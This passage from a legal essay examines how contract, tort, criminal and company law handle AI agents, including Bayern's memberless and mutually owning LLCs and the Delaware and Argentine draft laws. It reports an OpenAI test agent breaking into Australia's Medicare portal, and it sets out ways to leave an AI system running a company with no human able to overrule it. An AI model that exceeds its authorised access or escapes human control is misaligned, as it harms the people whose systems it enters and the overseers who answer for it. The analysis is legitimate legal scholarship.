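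One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning the circumstances. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test suits software that follows fixed rules, as B2C2's did, much better than it suits a modern AI agent. Suppose the kitchen supplier also sells through an AI agent, which accepts the $50,000 order. The engineers who trained the model have never heard of the café, and the supplier did not choose the price. A court would almost never find a person who actually knew of the mistake, so the café owner would lose. Mance's approach works better, and article 8 is similar because its test is what the supplier should have known. UNCITRAL considered a general rule that would have inferred a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which she deployed it,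 but it dropped the idea and left the matter to judges.

### The airline's chatbot, and some newer cases

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not give the reduction after travel, as another page of its website explained, and it refused to pay.

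In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline had to take reasonable care that the website was accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

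The decision binds no other court, and the sum was small. The case concerned careless information rather than contract, so it does not hold that a company must honour every promise its chatbot makes. But the airline did try to blame the software, as the sponsors of exclusion laws fear, and most courts would probably give the same answer as the tribunal.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that screening software made by Workday rejected him because of his race, age and disability. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers who used the software, because they had handed part of their hiring over to the company. On this theory, the agent is Workday, not its software. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants too, though nobody has yet proved any discrimination.

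In the other case, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things for her. Perplexity argues that the software acts for the customer and so may do whatever she may do. In March 2026 a federal judge provisionally sided with Amazon, reasoning that the customer's permission is not the same as Amazon's, and Perplexity appealed. An order can therefore be the customer's act under contract law even when a court treats the software's maker as the one who entered the website.

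### Wrongs that nobody ordered

A person who tells an AI agent to defraud someone is liable for fraud, just as if she had used a typewriter. Liability is difficult to assign when the agent does harm that no human wanted.

An injured person would usually claim in negligence. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and did not take reasonable care, and that this caused harm of a foreseeable kind. Treating the software as a tool binds the user in contract however careful they were, but makes them liable in negligence only if they were careless, for example by giving an AI agent access to files it did not need.

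Suppose a pharmacy's courier carelessly knocks down a pedestrian. The pharmacy must pay, however well it chose and trained him, because employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. If a delivery robot knocks the pedestrian down, that rule doesn't apply, because a robot is not a legal person and so can't be an employee. The pedestrian must instead show that the pharmacy or the manufacturer was careless. A legislature could make businesses liable for their AI systems as they are for their employees, without making the systems legal persons.

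Since the incidents of 2026, a company has a much weaker argument that nobody could have foreseen an AI research assistant breaking into a website.

A product liability claim is made against a manufacturer for selling something defective, often without having to prove carelessness. Courts have long disagreed about whether such claims cover software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue one against the chatbot company Character Technologies over the design of its app, after her son's suicide. The parties settled in January 2026, before a final ruling. A new European Union directive expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and lets a court presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Only human beings can claim under it, for losses such as injury, damaged property and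 destroyed personal data.

Even a successful claim is worth little if the defendant has no money, which is a particular worry with AI-run companies.

Criminal law is the hardest area of law to apply to an AI agent's acts. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, such as intention or knowledge, as well as a guilty act. The law does not treat the agent as a person, so a court cannot find intention in it, and the people who ran it may not have had any either. Operators who did not intend what their software did have a weak defence against a supplier who wants to be paid, but they can have a complete defence to a charge of hacking.

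### An AI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI had assigned the agent, which was not publicly available, to research medical spending in an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent retrieved some from the Medicare portal, including aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the incident relatively minor.

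OpenAI's delay in reporting the break-in made things worse. Emails and text messages tabled in parliament show that its security team had documented the incident by 12 August (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The company emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public, and staff there noticed the email the next day. The government's own systems had not detected the break-in.

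Australian politicians looked to OpenAI to answer for what the AI agent had done. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman declined to appear before a parliamentary inquiry in October, and the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Kwon began with an apology and said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that, until then, they had been free to decide whether to tell the victim.

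Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that Australia ought to prosecute OpenAI. In the same article, *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie explained why that would be hard. For the obvious charge, unauthorised access to restricted data, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company or its staff had intention or knowledge, although the AI agent may have acted in ways that none of them directed or foresaw. Australian law sometimes finds intention in a company whose culture tolerated the offence, but a prosecutor would need evidence of such a culture at OpenAI.

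No court has tested any of this. In November the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. When a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. The lack of a prosecution therefore doesn't show that the company acted lawfully.

A negligence claim would not have been much use either. Walsh's complaint that the company let its agents onto the internet with woeful oversight amounts to an accusation of carelessness. But compensation depends on loss, and the government's loss seems to have been mainly the cost of investigating and repairing the portal.

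The government responded by proposing new duties for AI companies. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its agencies and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Companies would have to report incidents quickly, and a new regulator could penalise them. The agencies also suggested that the government consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if an AI model does harm and the company that developed it did not take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Australia already has an offence of this type for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials.

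Such an offence would not require a prosecutor to show that anyone at the company wanted the harm. The argument would instead be about what counts as reasonable steps. Walsh thinks disconnecting the computer from the internet can be enough. That would have protected the portal, but it would also have ended a test of whether an AI agent can look things up online. A court would have to decide how much supervision makes such a test acceptable.

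## Can an AI system already run a company under existing law?

An AI system can already make most of an American company's ordinary decisions, as long as people own the company and can overrule it. It is less clear whether those people can all leave the company, with nobody left to overrule the system.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that an AI system can already run a company under existing law. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American type of business whose owners are called members. The members decide how to run the company in a private contract, the operating agreement, and the law gives them great freedom over its terms.

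### Bayern's four steps

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, started from the observation that Bitcoin lets software do business without a bank or an owner's finances behind it. He suggested that an LLC with no members could give such software a place in the law too. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
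2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. She transfers the system's hardware, and any rights in its software, to the LLC.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The LLC is already a legal person, and its operating agreement makes the AI system's output count as the LLC's decision without making the system a legal person. Other contracts also often let outside facts determine what the parties must do. A loan agreement, for instance, can tie the interest rate to a published index. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), Bayern states the general principle that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any state of a process that people can observe.

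If the AI agent that lets twelve flats ran an LLC of this kind, no owner could dismiss it. The tenant with the ruined furniture could still sue the LLC, and the state could still regulate or dissolve it. The agent would have to hire a lawyer when the LLC needed one, since a defendant that never answers a lawsuit loses by default.

There are legitimate reasons to want such a company. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues imagine a rich founder who wants to preserve a digital archive forever and does not trust future trustees to look after it.

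One objection to the second step is that an agreement to follow software may be too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the founder can make hers as precise as she needs. The serious dispute is about the fourth step.

### How long can an LLC have no members?

Many states base their LLC law on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. Under it, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. The statute lists its mandatory rules, and the 90-day limit is not among them. Bayern therefore concludes that the limit is a default rule, which the founder can replace with a much longer period in the operating agreement.

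New York's statute lets an LLC go without members for 180 days or whatever other period the operating agreement provides. Bayern reads Virginia's statute as letting people form an LLC without members and setting no default limit on how long it can stay that way. Lawmakers tolerated such gaps because lawyers like to form "shelf" companies before they have a buyer, and because a sole owner sometimes dies.

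Even if time ran out and the LLC dissolved, it could still own property and go to court while winding up, which can take years.

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), the lawyer Matthew Scherer rejects the fourth step. As Bayern recounts it, Scherer argues partly from New York's definition of an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", which he takes to mean that an LLC with no members is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that this definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section expressly provides for periods without members. Scherer also argues that the statutes are written for LLCs run by members or managers. But the model statute defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, and that wording could include an LLC with no members.

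Scherer's broader objection is that the result is absurd and courts would refuse to allow it. Bayern asks how the question would reach a court. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot runs the LLC. It is hard to say what wrong they have suffered, or who should get the house if a judge dissolves the LLC. If the LLC caused harm, Bayern thinks the law should address the harm rather than the LLC's lack of members.

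Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions, but his reading of the time limits is less convincing. New York allows 180 days so that the last member's legal representative can step in and continue the business. A founder who extends this to a thousand years is using the deadline to ensure that nobody ever does. Similarly, a shelf company is set up to receive its first member later, while Bayern's LLC is meant never to have another. A judge who interprets statutes by their purpose would have good grounds to reject the arrangement.

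German lawyers have debated companies without members since 1915. Bayern, Burri and colleagues report that most now think such a company can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves.

No court appears to have ruled on an LLC of this kind. Bayern's argument requires only one state whose law allows such an LLC, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal management. An LLC that is valid in Virginia could therefore do business in Ohio.

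### Two companies that own each other

Bayern's second method avoids the time limit. The founder creates two LLCs, A and B, each with an operating agreement that hands its decisions to software. She makes A a member of B and B a member of A, and then withdraws from both. Each LLC still has one member, so the rule on companies without members never applies.

Corporation law has long restricted arrangements like this. In Delaware, for example, a corporation cannot vote its own shares, even through another corporation it controls. LLC statutes usually have no such rule. Scherer wrote that he saw no provision that would obviously prevent the two-company arrangement, so he and Bayern disagree more about companies without members than about the practical outcome.

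A founder could also keep human members but leave them practically powerless. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum each to become members. Their agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change, and to be safe, the founder pays 20 of them to promise to vote no. Four friends who like the project could do the same thing more cheaply by agreeing that no one may interfere with the software unless all four consent. In a short piece for an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asked whether an LLC with no members really differs from one with thousands who can't act.

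There is some difference, because members can change their minds or ask a court to dissolve a deadlocked company, though courts rarely grant such requests. Leaving one friendly human as the sole member protects the software much less, since by default that person could rewrite the operating agreement and take the money.

### Why a state might want such companies

Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, accepts in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software can control a company, and he thinks this is dangerous. He doubts that American statutes allow LLCs without members, but he thinks the pair of LLCs works. His term "algorithmic entity" is narrower than "AI-run company" because it covers only entities in which software makes the decisions without human participation and its creator can no longer modify it.

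LoPucki's main concern is competition between governments. A business can incorporate in one place, operate almost anywhere else and remain under the company law of the place it chose. Governments earn fees from incorporation (more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s), so they have a reason to offer what founders want, usually less regulation and more privacy. If one state banned companies run by software, founders could incorporate in another, and existing companies could move their registration there.

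He expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime, where having no human in charge is the greatest advantage. The police cannot arrest or frighten a program, and an anonymous LLC would hide that a program was running it. Some founders might have better motives. For example, a donor might trust software more than a charity to follow her instructions.

Events since 2018 support part of this argument. LoPucki reported that a federal bill requiring companies to disclose the people behind them had little chance of passing. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from it. The Delaware and Argentine proposals would also create company forms designed for AI. But the exclusion laws in four states suggest that not every legislature wants to attract AI systems.

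The argument that companies run without humans would help criminals is less certain. Criminals can already hide behind a shell company fronted by a hired person, and a criminal program would still need a computer that the police could seize. Removing the last human would help criminals most where the software can move between computers and pay for them itself.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay made a similar legal point in *Science* in 2023 but were more hopeful, and an article on the news site Technical.ly sets out the same position. Several states do not require a human to oversee an LLC, and in some an LLC can exist without a human owner, for example after all the partners have died. One proposed solution is to teach AI systems to obey the law. If that worked reliably, it would address the cause of LoPucki's worry, but the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal is a reason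 not to rely on this yet.

### Where the law still asks for a human being

Bayern's method suits LLCs because the law has few rules about who runs them. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, an article in the Northwestern University Law Review, explains that corporate managers must be natural persons, while other firms can have any legal person, including another company, as a manager. It proposes keeping this division and allowing AI managers only in private firms that are not corporations. Today, even an LLC cannot formally appoint an AI system as its manager, because the system is not a legal person; the LLC can only agree to follow the system's decisions.

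Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person, and the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one to be. Tax offices and banks have their own requirements. To meet any of these, a founder might use a nominee, who lends their name while someone else makes the decisions. If an AI system makes the decisions, the nominee is its human proxy.

| Requirement | Would a nominee satisfy it? | What the nominee risks |
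|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation: all directors are natural persons | Yes, on paper | Paying damages if he deliberately ignores his duties |
| UK company: at least one director is a natural person | Yes, on paper | Damages, and a ban from being a director for up to 15 years |
| UK register of people who control a company | Not if he is hiding another person; unclear if there is only software behind him | Prosecution for false information |
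| US tax number: a "responsible party" who controls the company | No, unless he really has control | Prosecution for a false statement under penalty of perjury |
| US bank account: a person with significant responsibility for running the company, and any major owners | Only if he really has that responsibility | A closed account, or prosecution for lying to the bank |

Someone who becomes a director as a favour has the same duties as any other director. A UK director must exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, and since November 2025 new directors have also had to verify their identity. A Delaware corporation can promise not to claim damages from a director for carelessness, but this does not protect a director who knowingly neglects the job. In a 2013 case about a company operating in China, a Delaware judge warned directors that they have a duty not to be "dummy directors".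 A director who signs whatever an AI system drafts without reading it takes a similar risk.

Tax and banking rules require companies to identify humans with actual control. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires applicants for an employer identification number (EIN) to name a human who can direct the company and its money, and tells them not to name a nominee. Banks must identify a human with significant responsibility for managing the company and anyone who owns at least a quarter of it.

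Someone with real power to overrule the software can truthfully name himself on these forms as the person in control, even if he almost never uses that power, but one of Bayern's thousand strangers could not. The forms become harder to fill in truthfully as a founder removes more human control, and if no human controls the company, no one can truthfully be named.

A company could avoid the bank by keeping its money in a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone can create without showing identification. This was Bayern's starting point in 2014. A wallet would probably be enough for a business that sells online storage and takes payment in cryptocurrency, but it would be of little help to a company that buys flats, pays employees and files tax returns. Large cryptocurrency exchanges also check their customers' identities, as banks do.

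### Decentralised autonomous organisations

Some cryptocurrency projects already leave part of their management to code. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group whose members hold digital tokens and vote on proposals. Programs on a blockchain, a shared public record, then carry out the decisions. The code usually follows fixed rules and is much simpler than an AI agent.

In 2021 Wyoming expanded its definition of an LLC to include DAOs, according to *Wyoming's DAO Statutes* (2023). The original law let a DAO describe itself as "algorithmically managed" as long as somebody could update the code. A 2024 Wyoming statute created a non-profit form for groups of at least 100 members. Utah passed its own DAO law in March 2023, and Vermont has allowed LLCs to use blockchain technology for their governance since 2018.

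These laws allow code to carry out or even make a company's decisions, which weakens Scherer's argument that the idea is absurd. However, they do not make the code a member. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a student project on whether an AI system could be a Wyoming DAO's managing member or hold a membership interest. An AI system can control the password to a token wallet and vote with the tokens, but under ordinary law somebody else owns them.

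A DAO that never registers is in a worse position. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, sued Ooki DAO for running an illegal trading platform. The platform's founders had transferred it from an LLC to the DAO, hoping, according to the regulator, to avoid enforcement. Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, and in June 2023 a federal judge in California entered a default judgment, ordering the DAO to pay $643,542 and banning it from trading. He treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, and so as a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act.

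The judgment was against the group, not its individual members, although the regulator had argued that everyone who voted with tokens was personally liable. The judgment shows that people cannot escape a regulator by saying that only code is in charge. But because nobody defended the case, no one fully tested the regulator's arguments. The ruling also concerns a group of human token holders, so it does not mean that a program with no humans behind it would be a person under the same Act.

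### Did an AI agent called Manfred form its own company?

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a project that offers company formation and financial services to AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company. Its developer, Justice Conder, said that to the company's knowledge no AI agent had done this before. According to TradeBytes (2026), Manfred had a US bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. It was supposed to trade cryptocurrency, but the trading function wasn't ready.

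Reports disagree about whether a human signed anything. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) says that no human signed the founding documents. Claw Times (2026) says that an AI agent may form a company if a human co-signs the initial filing, which suggests one did. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* (2026) reports that Conder signed as the LLC's legal guarantor and would be liable for its debts, but gives no evidence. All three are weak sources. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* is more careful and presents the achievement as the developers' own account.

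The coverage also focuses on the wrong document, the IRS form for an EIN, which Manfred reportedly completed. That form registers a company for tax, but an LLC comes into existence when a state accepts its articles of organisation. JBizNews says that Manfred registered the company in Ohio, where Conder is based, but neither Claw Times nor Rentier Digital reproduces the articles, identifies who signed them or gives a registration number.

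Published accounts therefore do not confirm that Manfred formed the company without a human signature. They also do not show who owns it, whose name is on the tax and bank forms, or how much Manfred did without help.

The tax rules make the strongest version of the claim doubtful. An EIN application must name a human as the responsible party, and the applicant signs it under penalty of perjury. Either Manfred's application named a person who controlled the company, most likely Conder, or it was false. The bank would also have needed a person's name.

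Claw Times also claims that the LLC belongs to Manfred. Under ordinary law, software cannot own anything. Conder could have used one of Bayern's methods to leave the LLC without a human in control, but neither Claw Times nor Rentier Digital mentions an operating agreement of that kind.

Meow's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* makes the more modest claim that, in its similar service, the AI model does the paperwork while the human customer keeps control of the money. Manfred probably did much the same for a company that Conder or one of his businesses owns. Ohio's business register is open to the public, so ClawBank could settle most of the question by publishing the registration number and the operating agreement.

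## What would the Delaware and Argentine proposals create?

Bayern's methods rely on gaps in laws written for human-run businesses. Delaware and Argentina are considering laws that deal with AI-run companies directly. Under both proposals, the company is the legal person, and somebody has to own it. These terms are more conventional than the Argentine government's promotion of its plan as a way to create companies without humans. Neither proposal is in force as of December 2026.

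### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

More than 2 million companies have their legal home in Delaware, according to Spotlight Delaware, so other states tend to notice changes to its company law. In June 2026 a state committee that studies business uses of AI proposed a bill written mainly by John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer. The bill's 2 June text, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new kind of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). Approved businesses could try it in a "regulatory sandbox", a temporary trial in which the state relaxes some of its rules for them.

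An AIC has exactly one owner, called the member. Its founding certificate must describe its purpose in reasonable detail and state that an AI agent manages it. Its name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation. It may do any lawful business except banking.

The member picks the AI agent, which becomes the company's manager. The draft provides that "The manager is an agent of the AIC." Ordinary American law reserves that role for persons, but under the draft an AI system could bind a company as a human purchasing manager can. The draft also extends the word "person" to AI agents, but only where the word refers to the manager.

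Suppose an AIC buys kitchen equipment for cafés and its operating agreement limits each order to $5,000, but its AI agent signs an order for $50,000. The draft treats outsiders as knowing the contents of the AIC's public filings, but as knowing its operating agreement only if someone gave them a copy. A supplier who never saw the limit could therefore probably enforce the order against the AIC. If the agent had ordered a yacht, the dealer would have a weaker case, because the AIC's public statement of purpose mentions only kitchen equipment.

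The draft also addresses what a program knows, a question that divided the judges in *Quoine v. B2C2*. It presumes that an AI agent and its AIC know any fact that the agent has stored or can derive from its abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. A large language model can derive many facts from its training, so a court might presume that an AIC knows far more than any human manager would.

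The AI agent must document every action it takes in a signed record. The business behind the AIC must keep its records, including the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after it leaves the trial. State officials can inspect them on request. Krista Griffith, a state representative who worked on the proposal, told reporters that a lawyer would review the logs, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). The June draft does not require a lawyer's review.

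The member keeps the power to change the AI agent's abilities and training and to dissolve the AIC at any time. If the AIC has no AI agent, the member must appoint one within 30 days and run the business itself in the meantime. Under the draft, only the member may sue to enforce the AIC's rights, although Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file lawsuits.

Neither of Bayern's methods would work with AICs alone. An AIC without a member dissolves, and its operating agreement cannot change that. One AIC cannot be the member of another. But an ordinary Delaware LLC can be the member, and the draft has no rule about who must own that LLC. A founder could try to make one of Bayern's LLCs the member, so officials would need to check who owns or controls each applicant.

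### Getting into the trial, and out of it

A committee with ten voting members would decide which businesses may take part, and an applicant would need six votes. The voting members include the state's Secretary of State, attorney general and chief justice. The governor appoints the Secretary and four other voting members, and the Secretary appoints two more, so the governor or the governor's appointee chooses seven of the ten. Four legislators sit on the committee without a vote.

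Only a business formed in Delaware can apply. A person who wants an AIC would first have to set up an LLC to own it. The applicant describes the risks to the public, proves that it has enough capital, and swears that it can shut the AI agent down. It also lists the state rules it wants to be exempt from. Businesses in the trial remain subject to criminal and consumer protection law, and any agency that enforces a rule can veto an exemption from it. The committee normally has 30 days to decide, and a rejected applicant cannot appeal.

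During the trial, an AIC may test its service only with "counterparties", a term the draft defines to exclude individual people. The AI agent that lets twelve flats could not use an AIC to let them to ordinary tenants, though it could let offices to other companies. This rule protects customers better than bystanders, because an AIC's delivery robot could still injure a pedestrian while delivering parcels only to businesses.

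Before dealing with anyone, the AIC must disclose who its member is, that the member has some protection from liability, that Delaware does not endorse the service, when the trial ends, and where to complain. A business that deals with the AIC after receiving these disclosures agrees to bring any dispute to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury.

Delaware's draft bill would create a 30-month programme, beginning no later than six months after the bill becomes law. The committee would choose the closing date for applications. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency on AI-run companies* mistakenly reports that organisations would have 30 months to apply. Each business would have to finish its test within 24 months of getting a registration number. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

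When an AIC closes and publishes a notice, creditors with claims it doesn't know about have three years to sue. The Act could expire during that time, and the draft has no clause on what would then happen to those claims.

The Secretary of State, who runs the programme and chairs the committee, can suspend a business immediately and order its AIC dissolved. The Secretary needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the business has done, or is about to do, something on a list of prohibited acts. The list includes anything "harmful to the interests of this State", which could cover almost anything that embarrasses the state. The business can appeal to the committee but no further. Separately, a creditor, the Secretary or the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that is short of capital, is breaking the law, has strayed from its stated purpose or has had no AI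 agent for 30 days.

### When would the owner have to pay?

The member has limited liability, as in an ordinary LLC. But the draft leaves several ways to make the member pay:

- The member used the AIC for fraud or for a "willful violation of law". The draft counts a violation as willful if the member should have known that the conduct was of a prohibited kind, so carelessness can be enough.
- The member caused or allowed the AIC to do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose.
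- The AIC was short of capital when it caused the harm, and a court finds under ordinary law that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or its agent in law.
- The member did something wrong itself. If it put an AI agent in charge that it knew to be unreliable, an injured person could still sue it for negligence.
- The member took money out of the AIC knowing that this would leave it short of capital.

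WHYY's summary mentions capital, fraud and lawbreaking but leaves out business outside the stated purpose. It also treats a shortage of capital as enough to make the member liable. Under the draft, a shortage only removes the member's protection against two legal arguments, and the injured person still has to win one of them.

To count as adequately capitalised, an AIC must be able to stay in business and pay its debts as they fall due, and it must have enough capital for the kind of business it does. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or assets close to cash. The draft gives no figure for the minimum. If it were $100,000, an AIC with liabilities of $200,000 would need more than $300,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or assets close to cash.

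The capital rules also appear to have a serious drafting problem. The member must add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the AIC's creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose an AIC with $300,000 and no other debts loses a lawsuit and owes $5 million. Read literally, the draft requires the member to put in more than $4.8 million, which would leave it with practically no limited liability. But under another section, being the member does not by itself make it liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise".

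Zeberkiewicz compares the AIC's protection to that of any LLC, so he presumably did not intend the literal reading. But a creditor's lawyer would argue for it, so the legislature should choose between the two readings before it votes.

Under the draft, the member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care. But only the member can sue in the AIC's name, so enforcing those duties would ordinarily require the member to sue itself.

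### What Argentina means by a non-human company

Federico Sturzenegger, President Javier Milei's minister of deregulation, announced a plan to let non-human agents form companies, which Argentine law does not allow. According to El Cronista, he predicted that AI agents would make up 90 percent of the economy within ten years and wanted Argentina to earn money by being the first country to register them. The plan builds on a proposal by Emiliano Kargieman, an Argentine technology entrepreneur.

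The government's preliminary draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades*, dated 28 May 2026, is much less radical than the announcement. It would replace Argentina's entire companies statute, and few of its 277 articles concern AI. Under article 1, a company exists when "one or more persons" agree to contribute to a business. An AI system is not a person in Argentine law, so it could not form a company under this text.

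Article 14 creates the "automated company". This is a company of an existing type that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human labour for its ordinary operations. It must declare this in its articles and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It pays with its own assets for any damage its AI agents cause.

That last rule adds little, because companies already pay their debts with their own assets. Article 14 requires no official approval, activity log or special minimum of capital. It mostly adds a label, which at least warns suppliers that no person may be supervising the company. Argentina would make automated companies permanent and open to everyone, whereas Delaware would run a trial for selected businesses.

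Shareholders would generally have limited liability, except in simple partnerships. However, article 3 would let a judge hold shareholders liable if they used the company to break the law, act in bad faith or frustrate outsiders' rights, even without proof that they meant to defraud anyone. This could help someone injured by an automated company that its owners had deliberately left without money.

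Article 20 bans hidden shareholders, sham shareholders and people who lend their names, and article 21 makes them liable without limit for what the company cannot pay. A founder who registered a company in his own name as a front for another person would clearly risk that liability. It is less clear what happens if he lends his name to an AI system and then leaves it alone. Software cannot own shares, so he may simply be the real owner, with limited liability, of a company he never looks at.

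### Who would sit on the board?

The draft separates the people who run a company from those who represent it by signing for it and binding it. Under article 257, one or more human beings may legally represent a simplified company, a flexible type for smaller businesses. They must follow the instructions of the body that administers the company, and can be liable for damage if they disobey. Article 256 lets the owners decide the company's internal structure.

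The preliminary draft's provisions on choosing, paying and removing directors of larger companies do not mention AI agents. The bill the government sent to the Senate seems to have gone further. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires who analysed the bill found that it allowed boards made up of AI agents instead of humans.

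If that is right, an AI board could instruct a human representative, who would sign whatever the board decided and might have to pay damages for refusing. The statute would make him a human proxy by design. He could still refuse to break the law, since the draft also makes him liable for illegal acts.

Articles 258 to 265 create a separate type of company for DAOs. A DAO pays with its own assets for harm it causes, even if its code acted automatically. It must have at least one human legal representative, who acts wherever the law requires a human. A founder, called the promoter, signs the founding document. Until the DAO is on the public register, the promoter is personally liable for the costs of setting it up.

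Only members who have gone through an identity check may hold the DAO's tokens, and its software must keep each token linked to a known holder. This would make it hard for an AI system to join, even if it controlled the password to a wallet. A DAO that removed the identity checks from its code would dissolve once it registered the change. However, officials would need a court order to examine parts of the code that are trade secrets, which may make it difficult to find out who or what is actually making the decisions.

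### What the AI system gets, and what the owner gets

Delaware's draft would give an AI system more than Argentina's preliminary one, because it would make the system an AIC's manager and legal agent. Neither text would let the system own property or keep the profits. An AIC's member could replace it with another AI system at any time, and must be able to switch it off. In Delaware's draft the company owns the assets, although WHYY describes the AI agent itself as a kind of legal person that owns them.

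The Delaware member gets conditional limited liability and perhaps an exemption from some state rules. The owner of an Argentine automated company gets much the same limited liability as the owner of any other company.

| | Delaware AIC, draft of June 2026 | Argentine automated company, preliminary draft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal person | The AIC | The company |
| Owner | One member, which must be a Delaware business during the trial | One or more persons |
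| Manager | An AI agent | No special rule in article 14; the filed bill reportedly allowed AI boards |
| Admission | Vote of a state committee | Ordinary registration |
| Capital | Several tests, and a minimum set by the Secretary of State | No special rule in article 14 |
| Customers | Businesses and other organisations only | No special limit in article 14 |
| Record of the AI system's actions | Signed record of each one | No special rule in article 14 |
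| Duration | Tests of up to 24 months; the law expires after 36 | Permanent |
| The AI system gets | Power to manage the company and bind it | No right or office of its own in article 14 |
| The owner gets | Conditional limited liability and possible exemptions | Ordinary limited liability |

### Argentina's government changes its mind

Milei joined Sturzenegger in defending the plan. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied publicly, and Milei answered him. Harari thinks legal personality was safe enough while humans made a company's decisions, but he has long worried that an AI system could use it to own property and hire people by itself. Under the May text, this worry is overstated, because a person must own the company and can close it. It is more justified under the filed bill, especially if the owners are far away and the whole board is software.

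Sturzenegger defended the creation of non-human companies in the Senate on 24 June. Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, quotes him as saying there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe. The Buenos Aires researchers did see a reason for concern. According to iProfesional, they pointed out that nobody can yet guarantee that an AI system will keep to its goals or rules in every situation, especially one its developers did not foresee. They also thought that owners who are too far removed from the consequences have less reason to pay for supervision.

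Sturzenegger's comparison has some basis, since human managers also break rules. But a human director who does so can be fined, banned or jailed, and an AI director cannot. A company run by AI agents therefore needs somebody else to have a strong reason to make it follow the rules.

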